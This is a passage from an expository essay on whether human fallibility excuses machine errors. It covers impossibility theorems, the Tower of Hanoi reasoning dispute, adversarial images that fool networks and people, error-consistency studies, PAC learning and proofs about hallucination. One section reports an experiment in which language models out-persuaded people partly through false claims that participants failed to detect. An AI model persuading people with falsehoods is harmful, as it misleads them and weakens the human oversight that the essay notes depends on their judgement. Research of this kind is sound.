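The theorem matters less in practice for two further reasons. The sentences on which the answering program is guaranteed to fail are longer than the program, by at most about 3,300 characters in the programming language MATLAB. Bastounis and colleagues point out that only the code that handles arithmetic counts towards this length, and they expect it to be a tiny part of the whole. That may be true of ordinary software, but a language model has no separate part for arithmetic, so its guaranteed failure sentences could be many gigabytes long. The errors can also be harmless. In the simplified version above, the two rates differ by so little that the wrong plan would take Jen only immeasurably longer.

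Bastounis and colleagues do show failures on short questions. They gave problems like Jen's to three 2024 language models, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. Each model answered one example correctly and another wrongly, and could not check a proposed answer even when it had the correct one. These were ordinary mistakes for systems of the time. They illustrate the theorem, though the proof doesn't depend on them, and they don't show that later systems will fail on the same questions.

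### From programs to people

Bastounis and colleagues' proof covers only computer programs, though they summarize the result as showing that human-like intelligence brings human-like fallibility. The proof extends to people if a program could in principle reproduce human reasoning. Lucas and Penrose deny that one could, so using the paradox to refute them assumes the point at issue. Even if a program could reproduce human reasoning, nobody has a person's "code", so nobody can write down the question on which a given person must fail.

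The claim that people reason consistently rests on everyday examples. Anyone who reads that Lisa is 179 cm tall and John 178 cm will say that Lisa is taller, however the question is phrased. People are less consistent on harder questions. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1981 that many people change their choice between two responses to an epidemic when the same outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved. If people are not fully consistent either, the theorem does not establish how often they must err.

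Bastounis and colleagues also need the machine to accept questions of any length, since otherwise it might never be given the long failure sentences. They argue that a person at a screen with a scroll bar can say how the string 00…01 ends, however long it is, so a machine of human-level intelligence must be able to read strings of any length. This shows that people can answer some very long questions by skipping nearly all of the text, but it is not evidence that they could reason correctly about a billion-line computer program.

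Bastounis and colleagues write that people deal with the paradox by saying "I don't know." That plausibly describes a good expert, but the paper reports no experiment on people, and most of us have met someone who was confident and wrong.

The theorem still affects the human-error reply, because a designer who wants a program to handle every wording of Jen's problems can either let it sometimes abstain or accept that it will sometimes be wrong. "People make mistakes too" is therefore a poor excuse for a wrong answer from a system that could have abstained. The discussion of unacceptable risks below covers how well current systems abstain in practice.

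### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The human-error reply came up in the argument over Apple's puzzle experiments. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out working before they answer, on puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each size and used a simulator to check every move. A solution did not have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made it a failure.

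Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, solved the five-disc puzzle (31 moves) almost every time. The models began to collapse at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles and none with nine. When Shojaee and colleagues included the solution method in the instructions, so that a model only had to carry it out, the models still collapsed at about the same number of discs.

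Critics of the paper soon answered that people would fail too. Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, called this a weakness in the paper's argument and conceded that many people go wrong with eight discs. But he still thought machines should do what people cannot, and said that forgetting, which may excuse a person, does not excuse a machine with gigabytes of memory. He also passed on a message from Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead researchers, who denied arguing that the models are unintelligent because they have limits and humans do not. Mirzadeh based his case on how the models failed, especially that giving them the method did not help.

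None of these arguments rests on measurements of people. The paper's main experiments have no human participants, and Marcus gives no figures for his concession or for his remark that a bright seven-year-old can learn the puzzle. A reader commenting on *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* objected that a child with a wooden toy has a different task from someone who must write out every move in a fixed format without an error. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the claim that people would do as badly as the models.

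#### Were the failures like human slips?

A careful person who makes a random slip once in every 1,000 moves would complete seven discs without an error 88% of the time, eight discs 77% of the time and ten discs 36% of the time. Under all-or-nothing scoring, even a very low slip rate leads to frequent failure on long puzzles.

The models' errors do not fit this pattern well. With eight discs, their first error typically came around move 40. A steady error rate of one in 40 moves would spoil more than half of all five-disc solutions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got almost all of those right. The same model made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and its performance still collapsed. Something other than a steady error rate caused the collapse, though these results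 alone don't show what.

The blog post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* repeated the Hanoi test and found that, with nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would state that the full solution was too long, give the correct method, and then output a wrong list of moves without working it out. That would be a mundane explanation for one of the paper's odder findings, that the models wrote less working as the puzzles became very large. It doesn't explain the failures at eight discs, where, as Marcus points out, the 255 moves fit easily within the models' output limits.

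A second puzzle in the paper, River Crossing, caused more trouble. Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticizes the original experiments for including unsolvable puzzles, because a boat for three cannot carry six or more pairs across under these rules. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs, and note that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, where 11 crossings are enough. But the blogger found that models seemed to do much better on the three-pair puzzle under its older names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals". If so, the models were not reasoning consistently in the sense of Bastounis and colleagues, since only the wording of the puzzle had changed.

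#### May the machine write a program?

Language models can also write a program instead of listing the moves, as the blogger said he would do. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models wrote a correct program for 15 discs with very high accuracy. Alex Lawsen drafted the comment with the language model Claude Opus 4, and Marcus reports in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that it was a joke and contains mathematical errors. The comment also describes the 15-disc test as preliminary. The claim that models can write such a program is still credible, because the blogger reports the same thing and Marcus accepts that it is true in some cases.

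The blogger asks why anyone should judge a language model without the tools that ordinary chatbots already have. Shojaee and colleagues compare the models to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and is testing the student's understanding. Marcus thinks the need for a program supports his long-held view that neural networks should be combined with conventional software.

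Which view is right depends on the question. Someone who needs the discs moved should judge the whole system, including any program it writes. But that program shows little about whether the model can carry out a known method step by step, since the model may have seen the program many times in training. The result for unaided models also dates from 2025, and a system built from many language-model calls has since completed a version of the puzzle that takes more than a million moves without an error.

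### What the human-error reply proves

The criticism that the reply answers best has this form:

1. The machine gives a wrong output on some input.
2. Nothing that gives a wrong output on some input is intelligent.
3. Therefore the machine is not intelligent.

People give wrong outputs and are intelligent, so the second premise is false and the argument fails. One intelligent person who has made one mistake is enough to refute it, without any error rates. The same refutation works if the critic starts from a theorem instead of an observed mistake. But it shows only that this argument is bad. The machine may still lack intelligence for some other reason, as a random label-picker does.

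Pointing out that people also make mistakes does not answer Mirzadeh's argument, because the argument is based on how the models fail. A defender of the models would have to show that people who have the method in front of them fail in a similar way, or that failing that way is compatible with understanding.

The reply is also much weaker when the question is whether to rely on a machine. It puts people and machines level on worst-case loss, but they can still differ greatly in how often they err. The two wildlife classifiers in the first section had the same worst-case loss, yet one erred 300 times as often as the other.

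To show that a machine errs as rarely as people do, someone has to count the errors both make on the same inputs. Equal counts would not show that the machine is safe, because one machine's errors may do far more damage than a person's. They also would not show that human performance is good enough. It is not good enough for the Tower of Hanoi, since a few lines of ordinary code do better, and it may also be poor in work that people do now.

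Human error is also no defence when a company has claimed that its technology will do better than humans. Marcus describes a "bait and switch" in which companies promise a technology that will transform the world and then, when it fails, ask for understanding because humans make mistakes too.

Still, the reply is relevant when the criticism is about reliability. Anyone who accepts fallible people in a job but requires a machine to be infallible in it has to justify the difference. There may well be good reasons, since a machine may fail more often, fail on inputs that people find easy, or be open to deliberate attack. But these are claims about particular machines and uses, and each needs its own evidence.

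### When is the comparison a double standard?

Several philosophers and psychologists have argued that comparisons between people and machines are often unfair to the machines. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2023), Cameron Buckner calls one source of this bias anthropofabulation, which means defining a mental ability by an exaggerated picture of how well people exercise it and then finding that machines fall short. Lucas's mathematician who is never inconsistent is a good example of such a picture. Buckner also argues that common complaints about neural networks, including that they are brittle and that nobody can see how they reach their outputs, apply to people more than critics admit.

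The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), uses a distinction from linguistics and psychology. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A person with laryngitis, for example, may be unable to speak but still knows her language. Firestone asks for "species-fair" tests, in which people and machines face similar constraints, before anyone infers a difference in ability from a difference in behaviour. In the Hanoi dispute, a species-fair test would have people type every move in the required format, without pegs or discs to look at.

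Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024) and describe two mistakes. One is to overlook a side condition of the test that stops a model from showing an ability it has. The other is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem merely because people solve it differently. An output limit too short for a 15-disc solution is a clear example of a side condition. At eight discs the whole solution fits, so anyone who blames a side condition for that failure has to find a different one and show that removing it helps.

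These arguments can justify discounting a failure when judging what a machine understands, but not when deciding whether to use it. If a model understands the Tower of Hanoi perfectly but drops a disc at move 40 because of some quirk of its training, it has still made a mistake. Likewise, an employer may be sure that an exhausted pilot knows how to land and still refuse to let her fly.

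## Do people fail on unusual inputs in the way that networks do?

Pointing out that people make mistakes is enough to answer a critic who demands perfection from machines. A more ambitious argument is that people have adversarial examples too, so a network that labels an altered panda a bubble is only doing what we do. Researchers have tested this claim about human perception in several ways since 2018.

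### A glimpse of an altered photo

Attack software usually works from a network's internal numbers, and nobody has the equivalent for a brain. But changes that fool one network often fool others, so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photos to fool ten networks at once. Each network had an added first layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. They then showed the altered photos to 38 people.

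Participants chose between two answers, such as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each photo appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions) before a burst of random patterns replaced it. The alteration could change every pixel value by up to 32 out of 255. People can notice a change of that size, but someone with time to look still sees the original animal or vegetable.

Altering a photo also degrades it, so extra errors might show only that people struggle with poor pictures. To check this, the researchers also tested photos with the same alteration added upside down. Most people did worse when the alteration was the right way up: 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs, 23 of the 32 who judged vegetables, and 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes, though the overall difference in the spider and snake group was only borderline. In another test, neither answer was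 correct. For example, someone choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog", this time in up to 40 steps. People picked the intended answer more than half the time, so the alteration was pushing them towards a particular mistake.

The effect on people was small, though. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes a first experiment with the same numbers of participants as the 2018 study, probably a new analysis of the same data. It reports that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. Two networks that had not been used to make the 2018 alterations were fooled by them 57% to 89% of the time.

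People with unlimited time usually gave the right answer, but they still made more errors on altered photos. In a later cat-or-dog test with no time limit, 50 people had an error rate of 13.5% for altered photos and 8.9% for the comparison photos. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that an alteration of 32 steps may simply hide parts of the picture that people need.

### Tiny changes and unlimited time

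Their main experiments used much smaller alterations, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, and left the pictures on screen until the participant answered. Each experiment recruited about 390 participants online. Participants saw two versions of one photo and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. The photo might be of an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. Because neither version shows a cat, even a faint influence from the alterations can show up in the choice. Asking what the photo showed would have revealed little, because nearly everyone would have answered correctly.

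About 54% to 56% of the time, people chose the version that the networks predicted, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the experiment with pictures like the omelette, they chose it 52% of the time when the alteration was smallest. A network not used to make the alterations chose the predicted version 85.3% of the time.

When participants had to name the object in a single altered photo, they made few errors even at 16 steps. The alterations biased their choices when they were forced to guess, but did not make anyone mistake an omelette for a cat. This is weak evidence that people have adversarial examples. It does show that the patterns networks respond to are not just meaningless noise to people, contrary to what many researchers had assumed.

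People's judgments also depended on the kind of network used to alter the picture. When shown one alteration from a convolutional network and one from a transformer, they more often found the transformer's version closer to the target. A convolutional network scans a picture with small local filters, while a transformer compares patches across the whole picture. The transformer's changes tended to follow the edges of objects.

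### Alterations from hardened networks

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports a far stronger effect. The researchers used networks hardened against attack to make alterations that were small in total but strongly affected which category people saw. They could also steer people towards a category they had chosen. Alterations from ordinary networks did not do this. The "wormholes" of the title are pictures that differ only slightly from one another but that people see as belonging to very different categories.

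A likely explanation is that a hardened network ignores the faint, scattered changes that mislead an ordinary one. An alteration has to add something visible, such as a hint of fur or an ear, to change the hardened network's answer, and people respond to that too. The researchers call their estimates of human sensitivity lower bounds because the networks are imperfect models of human vision, and better models might find more image changes that alter what people see.

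If everyone who looks at the altered photo sees a dog, however, it is unclear whether they are mistaken or the photo has become a picture of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label people had given the original photo. They pointed out that anyone who wants to fool people who have unlimited time to look will need some other standard of correctness. In nearly every comparison that uses photos, the right answer is whatever people see when they look carefully, which gives people an advantage they don't have when the task is to say whether a number is prime.

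### Can people guess the machine's mistake?

Researchers have also tested whether networks' errors make sense to people. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 1,800 people images that had fooled networks, in eight online experiments with no time limit. In most of the experiments, participants were told that a machine had labelled each image, and they tried to guess the label.

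The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, had classified as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Participants saw AlexNet's label beside one drawn at random from the other images, and picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. A harder version offered AlexNet's top two labels for each image, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a golden blob. More people picked the top label than the second on 71% of the images. Later experiments used pictures like television static, altered handwritten digits, photos with a noisy patch in one corner, and three-dimensional objects with odd textures. In each of the eight experiments, between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance.

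With all 48 labels to choose from, someone could agree with the machine "more often than chance" by matching it on only a few images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that the agreement was weak, varied greatly between people and between images, and came from educated guesses based on features such as colour. In five new experiments that controlled for factors such as the choice of images and of possible answers, agreement fell almost to chance. Even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label, people seldom agreed with them.

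Guessing which mistake a machine made is different from making that mistake oneself. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people distinguish between looking *like* a dog, as a cloud may, and looking as if it *is* a dog. An image classifier cannot draw that distinction because it has to pick a label from its list. This is a fair defence of a network that calls a golden blob a bagel, since the list has no label for blobs, but it does not excuse the error on the altered panda, for which the right label was available. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could see the machine's answer in pictures of that sort, where thousands of tiny changes cover the whole image.

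### Persuasion

Recent evidence outside vision comes from conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

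The models raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. Ordinary online workers raised it by 4.7 points. A group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3, although they had helped to choose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win cash prizes. Some of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They reached 9.7, which was not a statistically reliable improvement. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average.

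The effect also extended to money. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence.

A policy opinion is not a label that can be right or wrong, so a shift of 13 points is not in itself an error, and may be an improvement if the person has learned something true. The result is relevant here because participants were bad at judging the truth of what they read. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones.

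However, the models won mostly by writing more, and there is no sign of a hidden weak spot like the one in the panda classifier. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half, and the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Much of the shift in opinion also wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

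The participants were also paid to sit through a long exchange with a stranger. People who would never agree to one might respond differently.

### Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

People can misread a blurred or noisy photo even when no one is trying to fool them. If people and networks misread the same blurred photos, the reply that humans also make errors would be more convincing, because the fault would seem to lie in the photos. Equal accuracy would not show that their errors match, because two systems can each get 80% of the pictures right and fail on completely different ones.

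Counting shared errors is not enough either, as some overlap arises by chance. Researchers therefore use a measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A person and a network agree on a photo when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 80% of photos and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, the error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A value of 1 would mean that they fail on the same photos, and a value of 0 would mean that their errors overlap no more than chance predicts.

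Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared human labels for CIFAR-10 photos with the output of networks trained on such labels. The three sets of human labels were about 82% correct. Networks trained with 13 different methods were between 84.5% and 90% correct, despite the errors in their training labels. The networks tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when they had learned from different people's labels or had different designs. People's mistakes differed from the networks' and, to some extent, from one another's.

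Part of that difference may be carelessness. An accuracy of 82% is low for ten familiar categories, and the slips of hurried online workers would not match anyone else's errors. But carelessness does not easily explain why the networks became much less accurate on photos where their confidence scores were low, while people's accuracy hardly changed. People did better than the networks on those photos, but the photos that people took a long time to classify or disagreed about were hard for the networks too. A simple scheme that combined human and machine answers did better than people alone, a machine alone or a pair of machines, which would be impossible if people failed wherever machines did.

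*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison so far, covering 31 networks and 14 sets of images, most of them distorted, such as by blurring, added noise or reduced contrast. A blur setting of "5" isn't comparable to a noise setting of "5", so the researchers ranked every distortion by how far it lowered people's accuracy. They then compared errors separately on moderately hard and very hard photos, and left out photos so degraded that people were only guessing. The table shows how the three kinds of network compared. Vision–language networks are trained on pictures together with text.

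| Kind of network | Errors on moderately hard photos | Errors on very hard photos |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | More like people's than a transformer's are, especially with random noise | Least like people's, with almost no overlap under heavy blur or noise |
| Vision transformer | Least like people's overall, but closer than a convolutional network's under blur | More like people's, especially when small parts of the picture have shifted |
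| Vision–language | More like people's than a transformer's are | More like people's, especially under heavy blur |

When a person and a network both mislabeled a moderately hard photo, several networks chose the same wrong label as the person almost as often as another person did. With low contrast, people and networks failed on the same faint photos but chose different wrong labels. Vision transformers were often the most accurate on clear photos, but their errors on moderately hard ones were the least like people's.

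No network agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. Whether one person gets a distorted photo wrong predicts whether the next person will better than any network's answer does. However, the comparison had only four participants for each level of distortion, and the networks are older designs, so newer ones may come closer. The improvement may not be steady, since a network that errs much as people do on slightly noisy photos may have almost nothing in common with them on very noisy ones.

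### Nobody has searched people as thoroughly

The effects in these experiments are much weaker in people than in networks, but researchers have also searched much less thoroughly for human failures. An attacker can try as many alterations on a network as necessary, while each participant in the 2018 experiment made between 140 and 950 choices. In the spheres experiment, 20 million random trials missed the nearby errors, so a few hundred trials would almost certainly miss a comparable flaw in a person.

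Gilmer and colleagues' bound for spheres is not limited to networks, and Veerabadran and colleagues mention a similar theoretical argument about images: any person or machine that sometimes misclassifies noisy, high-dimensional images should have adversarial examples. If so, people probably have them too, though not necessarily the same ones as networks.

Researchers can find some human failures by attacking a substitute for the brain. For vision, they used the hardened networks that produced the wormholes. For simple games, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained a network in 2020 to imitate how people choose, then trained a second program to steer the network's choices. The second program could steer real players too. Better imitations should make these attacks more effective, so researchers will probably find more human failures.

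People also have an advantage, because they can look again. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations of why their alterations lost most of their effect when viewers had more time. One is that the brain has many connections that carry signals backwards and sideways, which may correct a bad first impression, whereas all ten networks used in the attack passed signals in one direction only. The other is that people with time to look may have weaknesses of their own, which an attack designed on one-way networks cannot reveal. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

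The size of the alterations differs as well. In a well-known example, a network labels a panda a gibbon after changes to pixel values smaller than one step out of 255, too small to store in an ordinary image file. Zhou and Firestone argue that people's immunity to such changes may reflect the limits of their eyes and screens more than any better understanding of pandas. They add that rotating or rescaling such an image slightly usually restores the right label. The image would therefore almost certainly not fool a camera on a car, and visible patches are the more realistic threat. Their argument bears on whether networks and brains recognize objects in a similar way. But when a digital file goes straight into a classifier, the network still gives the wrong answer, while a person looking at the same file does not.

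### If human judgement breaks down too

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggests thinking of a person as a machine intelligence that nobody designed with much foresight and that is partly made of modules that learn from examples. He used to assume that people have the equivalent of software bugs, which appear in rare cases. He came to think it more likely that people behave sensibly only within a small region of possible situations, and badly outside it. He thinks this applies most to values and moral judgement, where the inputs include new technologies, unfamiliar choices and arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

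Other researchers have objected that people can stop and think. Someone whose first reaction to a strange situation is wrong may notice that the situation is strange, and careful reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in. The panda classifier, by contrast, fails on a picture almost identical to ones it gets right. A practical objection is that even if people do fail on some inputs, the remedies are likely to be quite different from those for networks.

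Dai agrees that intuition and reasoning can check each other, which often protects people from manipulation by others. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards what they already want to believe. He regards cults and conspiracy theories as failures of this check, and doubts that it would withstand a much more powerful search for weaknesses. The persuasion experiments give his view only limited support, because the models used no special technique and most of the effect faded. They do show that people can be bad at noticing false claims in a fast, fluent argument.

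If Dai is right, human failures on unusual inputs are another safety problem. People are usually asked to check the work of unreliable machines, and a machine that does exactly what its operators want is only as safe as their judgement. Differences between human and machine errors are more encouraging here than similarities would be, because a person who fails on different photos from the machine can catch some of its mistakes.

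## Why judge by the error rate on real data?

An error rate can distinguish a person from a network even though both fail on some inputs. A program can also often reach a low error rate from a realistic number of examples, and learning theorists have worked out the conditions under which this is possible.

### What examples can guarantee

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a criterion for successful learning that researchers now call "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A program receives random examples with the right answers and produces a rule for answering new inputs. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its rule has an error rate of at most ε on new inputs from the same distribution as the examples. Whoever sets the task chooses ε and δ. Valiant also required the program to finish in a reasonable time.

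The word "approximately" allows for inputs so rare that the examples are unlikely to include them. "Probably" allows for an unlucky sample, such as a thousand wildlife photos that all happen to come from sunny days.

A short calculation shows how much easier this is than an every-input guarantee. Suppose the program has a list of N candidate rules, one of which is always right, and it picks any rule that fits all of its m examples. A rule with an error rate above ε gets a random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Since the list holds fewer than N bad rules, the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below N · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

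m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With a million candidate rules, 1,682 examples are enough to get the error rate down to 1%, with a 5% risk that an unlucky sample prevents this. With a trillion rules, only 3,063 examples are enough. The narrow bump that made the learner fail in Berner and colleagues' theorem barely affects the error rate.

The formula's guarantee holds for every data distribution, but only if the developer's list of rules includes the right one.

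### No method works in every possible world

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, according to the "no-free-lunch" theorems that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, somebody predicts whether that day's oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on previous days. There are eight possible histories. The table compares two prediction methods.

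| What happens | Errors if the prediction is always "tasty" | Errors if the prediction is "same as yesterday" ("tasty" on day one) |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |

Each method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and an error every day in the remaining one. The same is true of all 128 possible methods, including one that predicts the opposite of whatever has happened so far. If all eight histories are equally probable, every method is wrong half the time on average.

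Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, a developer who tests several networks on fresh data and keeps the best has no better justification than one who keeps the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion because it gives every possible history equal weight. Three breakfasts, each tasty or not, have eight possible histories. If all eight are equally probable, the third breakfast has a fifty-fifty chance of being tasty even after two tasty ones, and the same holds for any longer run. Equal weights therefore assume that nobody can learn from experience, which is why all learning methods then do equally badly. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers other weights has to justify them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has to justify his, because his claim depends on equal weights and theirs doesn't depend on any.

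They still make the weaker claim that for every method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. In one textbook version, a learner sees examples of no more than half of the possible inputs. For some data distribution and some set of correct answers, its expected error rate on new inputs is above a quarter, although another learner would make no errors. Any such method therefore needs a built-in preference for some patterns over others, called a bias.

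Many standard algorithms leave the choice of bias to the developer, who supplies a set of candidate rules like the list of N rules above. Learning theory can show that the algorithm will find a rule about as good as the best in the set, but not that the set contains a good rule for wildlife photos, because that depends on what animals look like and where the cameras are.

So a developer can't use a general theorem to predict how well a network will do its job, and has to test it on the kind of input it will meet in that job. If we required a method to succeed in every possible world, no method would qualify.

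It is less clear that the theorems apply to people. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the theorems cover only methods that someone could write down as a formal rule, and everyday human reasoning may not be such a method. But people have no guarantee either. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we can suppose, without contradiction, that a habit of inference that has always worked will fail tomorrow.

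### Infinitely many errors, almost no probability

A similar dispute concerns language models, which sometimes produce fluent but false statements that researchers call hallucinations. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that every language model errs on infinitely many inputs, for some choice of the correct answers. Their proof is a diagonal argument, the technique that Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. It runs as follows:

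1. List every possible question as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. This is possible because each question is a finite string of characters.
2. List the language models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. Such a list can cover every model that runs within the usual limits on computing time.
3. Define the correct answer to s₀ as something that h₀ does not answer, the correct answer to s₁ as something that neither h₀ nor h₁ answers, and so on down the list.

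Model h₀ is then wrong on every question, h₁ on every question from s₁ onwards, and h₅₀₀ on every question from s₅₀₀ onwards. Better training data or a different design cannot help, because the improved model is already on the list.

Xu and colleagues conclude that real language models must also hallucinate, because the formal world in their proof is part of the real one. This does not follow from the diagonal argument alone. The proof defines the correct answers so that they differ from the models' outputs, but real facts, such as the capital of France, do not depend on what a model outputs. Some real problems cannot always be solved by any program, such as determining whether an arbitrary piece of software will ever stop running. But a model can get such a problem wrong and still correctly answer nearly everything its users ask.

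Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that a language model can make infinitely many errors. They prove a stronger version, in which there is a single set of correct answers on which every possible language model makes infinitely many errors. But they object that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked.

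They illustrate this with whole numbers. Suppose that users ask question number 0 half the time, number 1 a quarter of the time, number 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. Question i then has a probability of (1/2)^(i+1), and all the probabilities add up to 1. Now take a model that answers the first m questions correctly and every later one wrongly. It errs on infinitely many questions, and their total probability is

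(1/2)^(m+1) + (1/2)^(m+2) + (1/2)^(m+3) + … = (1/2)^m

A model that has learned the first 10 answers errs about once in a thousand questions. With 20 answers it errs about once in a million, and with 30 about once in a billion. In all three cases, it still answers infinitely many questions wrong, and its worst-case loss is still 1.

### A program that memorizes everything

Suzuki and colleagues' main theorem generalizes this point. They describe a training method that, given enough data, brings the probability of a hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are and however often users ask each question. Like Valiant's criterion, the theorem allows a small chance that the guarantee fails because of an unlucky set of examples.

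The theorem assumes that all the training answers are acceptable, though Suzuki and colleagues say it would essentially be enough if the most frequent answer to each question were acceptable. It also assumes that the training questions are independent random draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.

The program in the proof stores every training question with its answer. When a user asks a stored question, it repeats the stored answer, and otherwise it returns an empty reply. This works because very long questions are rare and there are only finitely many shorter ones. The chance that a question with probability p is missing from m random examples is (1 − p)^m, which shrinks towards zero as m grows. With enough examples, the total probability of the missing questions is very small.

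The amount of data needed can be huge, however, because it grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ different strings of 20 characters, and in the worst case the program needs to see most of them. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no training method can avoid exponential growth without further assumptions. With too little data, for any training method there are some correct answers and some distribution of questions for which the trained program is expected to be wrong at least half the time. Developers also cannot work out in advance how much data they need unless they know something about how long users' questions tend to be.

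This program is useless in practice because it cannot answer new questions. Suzuki and colleagues offer it only as a tool for the proof, and they do not think real language models need so much data, because real language has regularities that a better method can use. The theorem shows that when a model often hallucinates, the diagonal argument is not the reason. The cause must lie in the data, the training method or the limits of computing power, which developers can at least try to improve. The theorem does not show that any existing model has a low error rate or will ever have one.

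It is no longer a mathematical question whether a small enough probability is negligible, and Suzuki and colleagues accept that the answer may depend on the use. They point to data compression, where engineers have long accepted such errors. Suppose somebody tosses a coin that lands heads one time in ten and records a very long series of tosses. Claude Shannon proved that about 0.47 bits per toss are enough to store the record with almost no risk of losing it. The vast majority of possible records do not fit, but they almost never occur. The comparison is good for everyday use, though losing a file is less serious than, say, getting the wrong dose of medicine.

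### What if tomorrow's questions are different?

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, disputes the assumption that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. He calls this a "closed world". In an open world, space, time and the range of tasks have no fixed limits, so the future may differ from everything in the training data. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same hour every day and concludes that this will always continue, but is then slaughtered.

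Bowen Xu distinguishes two types of hallucination. In the first, a model contradicts its training data, and developers can in principle correct this because the data are finite. In the second, the model generalizes from its data to a new case and gets it wrong. He considers the second type inevitable because no finite experience can guarantee that a pattern will continue. Training another program to catch the errors does not solve the problem, because that program also has to generalize to new cases.

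A model could avoid many errors by saying "I don't know", but Bowen Xu thinks one that did so for every unfamiliar question would be little better than a database. A model that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2, which the memorizing program in Suzuki and colleagues' proof could not do.

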